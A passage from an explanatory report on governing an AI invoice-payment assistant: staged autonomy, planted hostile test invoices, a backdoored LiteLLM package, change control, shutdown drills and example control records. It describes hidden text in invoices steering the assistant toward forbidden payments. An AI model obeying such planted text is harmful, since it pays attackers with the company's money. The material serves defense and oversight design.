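Checking 1,500 payments a month at two minutes each takes about 50 hours. If 3,000 payments contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. With 9,000 automatic payments a month, there could still be nine errors a month, so the limits in stage 3 are small.

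A clean record is much weaker evidence about attacks. If one invoice in 1,000 is hostile, those 3,000 invoices contain only about three hostile ones. The company therefore needs to plant test invoices at every stage, even if the assistant handles genuine ones well.

The assistant should need a signature to move up a stage but should move down automatically. If it pays an unregistered account in stage 4, software withdraws its payment tool and returns the assistant to stage 2 until the company has found the cause.

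GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited its coding agents in a similar way. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and a list of approved tools before it started extending access to other agencies.

An agent can also have more autonomy for some actions than for others. According to IMDA, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos says that a reviewer audits a sample of the automatic actions every two weeks and that all of these actions are reversible. But they include password resets and access requests.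 If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again but can't undo the exposure of data the impostor has already read.

Authority can also expire after each job. Before each monthly payroll run at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director issues a credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and the total it may transfer. The agent sees only reference codes, never bank details or salaries. The invoice company could issue a similar credential each morning, so a thief who copied it could use it for a day at most.

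### Checking suppliers

The assistant depends on software that the company didn't write. In March 2026, an attacker put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. The compromised version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports. A control layer that checks tool calls might not detect this kind of backdoor, because the malicious code can act without making a tool call.

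The agencies recommend a registry of trusted outside components and an approved list of tools and versions. The company should also wait a few days before installing routine updates. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the compromised LiteLLM version. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so a second person should check their source and test them before installation.

ETSI requires organisations to assess outside providers and to justify in writing any use of poorly documented or poorly secured components. IMDA suggests asking whether a supplier's agent has its own identity and whether the customer can see its tool calls. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the customer can choose another product or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. The drug company MSD restricts access by default, confining agents built into suppliers' products to those suppliers' own systems.

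### Controlling changes

The LiteLLM backdoor arrived as an update, and the company's own changes can be just as harmful. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a new business use, worsening performance or a new legal requirement. It also suggests lighter reviews for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, because fully reviewing every small edit would take too long.

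However, a small edit to a prompt can change how a model responds to hidden text. The company should therefore grade changes by what they could affect:

- For new wording in a prompt or form, the automated attack tests must pass and the system owner must approve.
- For a new model, tool, document source, filter or payment rule, the company repeats the full test. A second person approves the change, and the assistant returns to stage 2 for at least a week.
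- For a higher spending limit or a new use of the output, the finance director must also sign.

Staff may tighten a rule immediately and do the paperwork afterwards. Loosening one always has to wait for approval.

*AI Insights* warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully between model versions or vendors. ETSI requires organisations to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but only recommends that developers treat major updates as new versions and log changes to system prompts. The invoice company should do all three. It should also lock the model version in its settings so that the model doesn't change without warning. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the company has to budget for retests.

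### Retiring the assistant

When the company replaces the assistant, someone should cancel the old assistant's credentials the same day and remove it from the list of approved agents. An unused credential can still cause damage, as the forgotten token at PocketOS did. The system owner should also tell everyone who relies on the output about the change, including departments that copy it into their own reports.

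ETSI requires organisations to involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete the applicable data and settings. The company should still keep the logs for their normal period, in case a fraud comes to light later.

The company also needs people who can still do the work. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to perform a process after agents take it over. If clerks handle 100 invoices a month entirely by hand, the company can suspend or retire the assistant and still pay at least some of its suppliers.

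### What organisations have in place

Surveys provide more data on incidents than on controls. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by IT Brew, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident, with consequences including data exposure, disruption and financial loss. This figure doesn't show how many enterprises had approval rules, tested shutdowns or named owners. A company with good logs may also report more incidents than one that doesn't look for them.

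Ariel Fogel, who co-led OWASP's June report on agent security, thinks most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits Microsoft's statement that most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a home-made allow-list.

The same OWASP report introduced a maturity model that organisations can use to grade themselves. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, explains that the model rates both the kind of agents an organisation uses and how well it governs them, from improvised rules at level 0 to emergency shutdowns and live monitoring at level 3. He objects that it leaves out who validated the claimed level. This is a serious gap, because a company could claim level 3 on the basis of a shutdown switch that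 nobody has tested.

### The record for the invoice assistant

The company's record should therefore include the latest proof for each control. Here is a completed example for December 2026, with invented results:

- System: invoice assistant, stage 4, fixed model version
- Permitted use: matching invoices to orders and paying registered suppliers
- System owner: head of finance systems, with the payments manager as deputy
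- Accepted loss: $100,000, signed by the finance director on 1 December 2026; payments stop if nobody renews it within a year

| Control | Owner | Latest proof | Suspend automatic payments if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that reads invoices has no tools | Head of finance systems | All 200 attempted tool calls failed | One succeeds |
| Hidden text can't cause a forbidden payment | Head of finance systems | None went out in 300 new test scenarios | One goes out, in a test or in real use |
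| The supplier register is correct | Head of purchasing | Phone calls confirmed all 37 accounts changed since September | Anyone changes an account without a call |
| Automatic payments stay within $5,000 each and $50,000 a day | Treasury manager | The software stopped test payments above both limits | A payment exceeds either limit |
| Payments don't exceed the value of goods received | Warehouse manager | A recount of 30 deliveries matched the records | A recount finds a delivery that never arrived |
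| People check unusual payments | Head of accounts | Approvers stopped 19 of 20 planted requests | They miss more than two of 20 |
| The log is complete | IT manager | Every payment on November's bank statement had an entry | A payment has no entry |
| Staff notice fraud within two days | Head of accounts | They noticed a planted case after 26 hours | Noticing one takes more than two days |
| Someone can stop the assistant at any hour | Head of accounts | A night-time drill took six minutes | A drill takes more than 15 minutes |
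| Only approved components run | IT manager | All running versions matched the approved list | An unapproved version appears |

Suspending automatic payments doesn't have to stop all work, because the assistant can usually keep preparing payments for people to release. But if the model that reads invoices has gained access to a tool, the company should shut down the whole assistant.

The bank statement check is stronger evidence than the approvers' score because it covers every payment in the month. The score comes from only 20 requests, so the approvers could actually be missing about one in five. The head of accounts should combine the results from several months and watch how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they decide. IMDA notes that few rejections or very short response times may mean people are approving requests without looking at them.

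Someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor, should repeat three of the proofs each quarter without warning, choosing different ones each time. That covers all ten within a year and answers Saleme's question about who validated the claims.

### A version for a small organisation

A firm with six employees and 200 invoices a month can't divide these controls among six managers. It can give the assistant less power instead. ETSI lets organisations consider cost when they choose controls, as long as the result fits the risk they are willing to take. If the assistant only prepares payments, checking all 200 takes about seven hours a month, and the record can be much shorter:

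| Control | Owner | Proof | Stop using the assistant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't access the bank or edit the supplier list | Director | Its login failed at both | Its login works at either |
| The bookkeeper phones suppliers about new or changed accounts | Bookkeeper | The director's latest fake request failed | A fake request gets through |
| The bank requires two people to release a payment | Director | The bank refused a payment with one approval | One person can pay alone |
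| Every payment has a genuine invoice | Outside accountant | The accountant matched last month's statement to the invoices | A payment has no genuine invoice |

The firm probably can't control when its supplier updates the assistant, so the bookkeeper can keep ten old invoices and two fake ones, run them through the assistant every month, and compare the results with the previous month's. If the bookkeeper or the director is away, payments should wait or the outside accountant should stand in. The person who remains shouldn't borrow the other's login, because the firm would then lose the only check that doesn't depend on the assistant.
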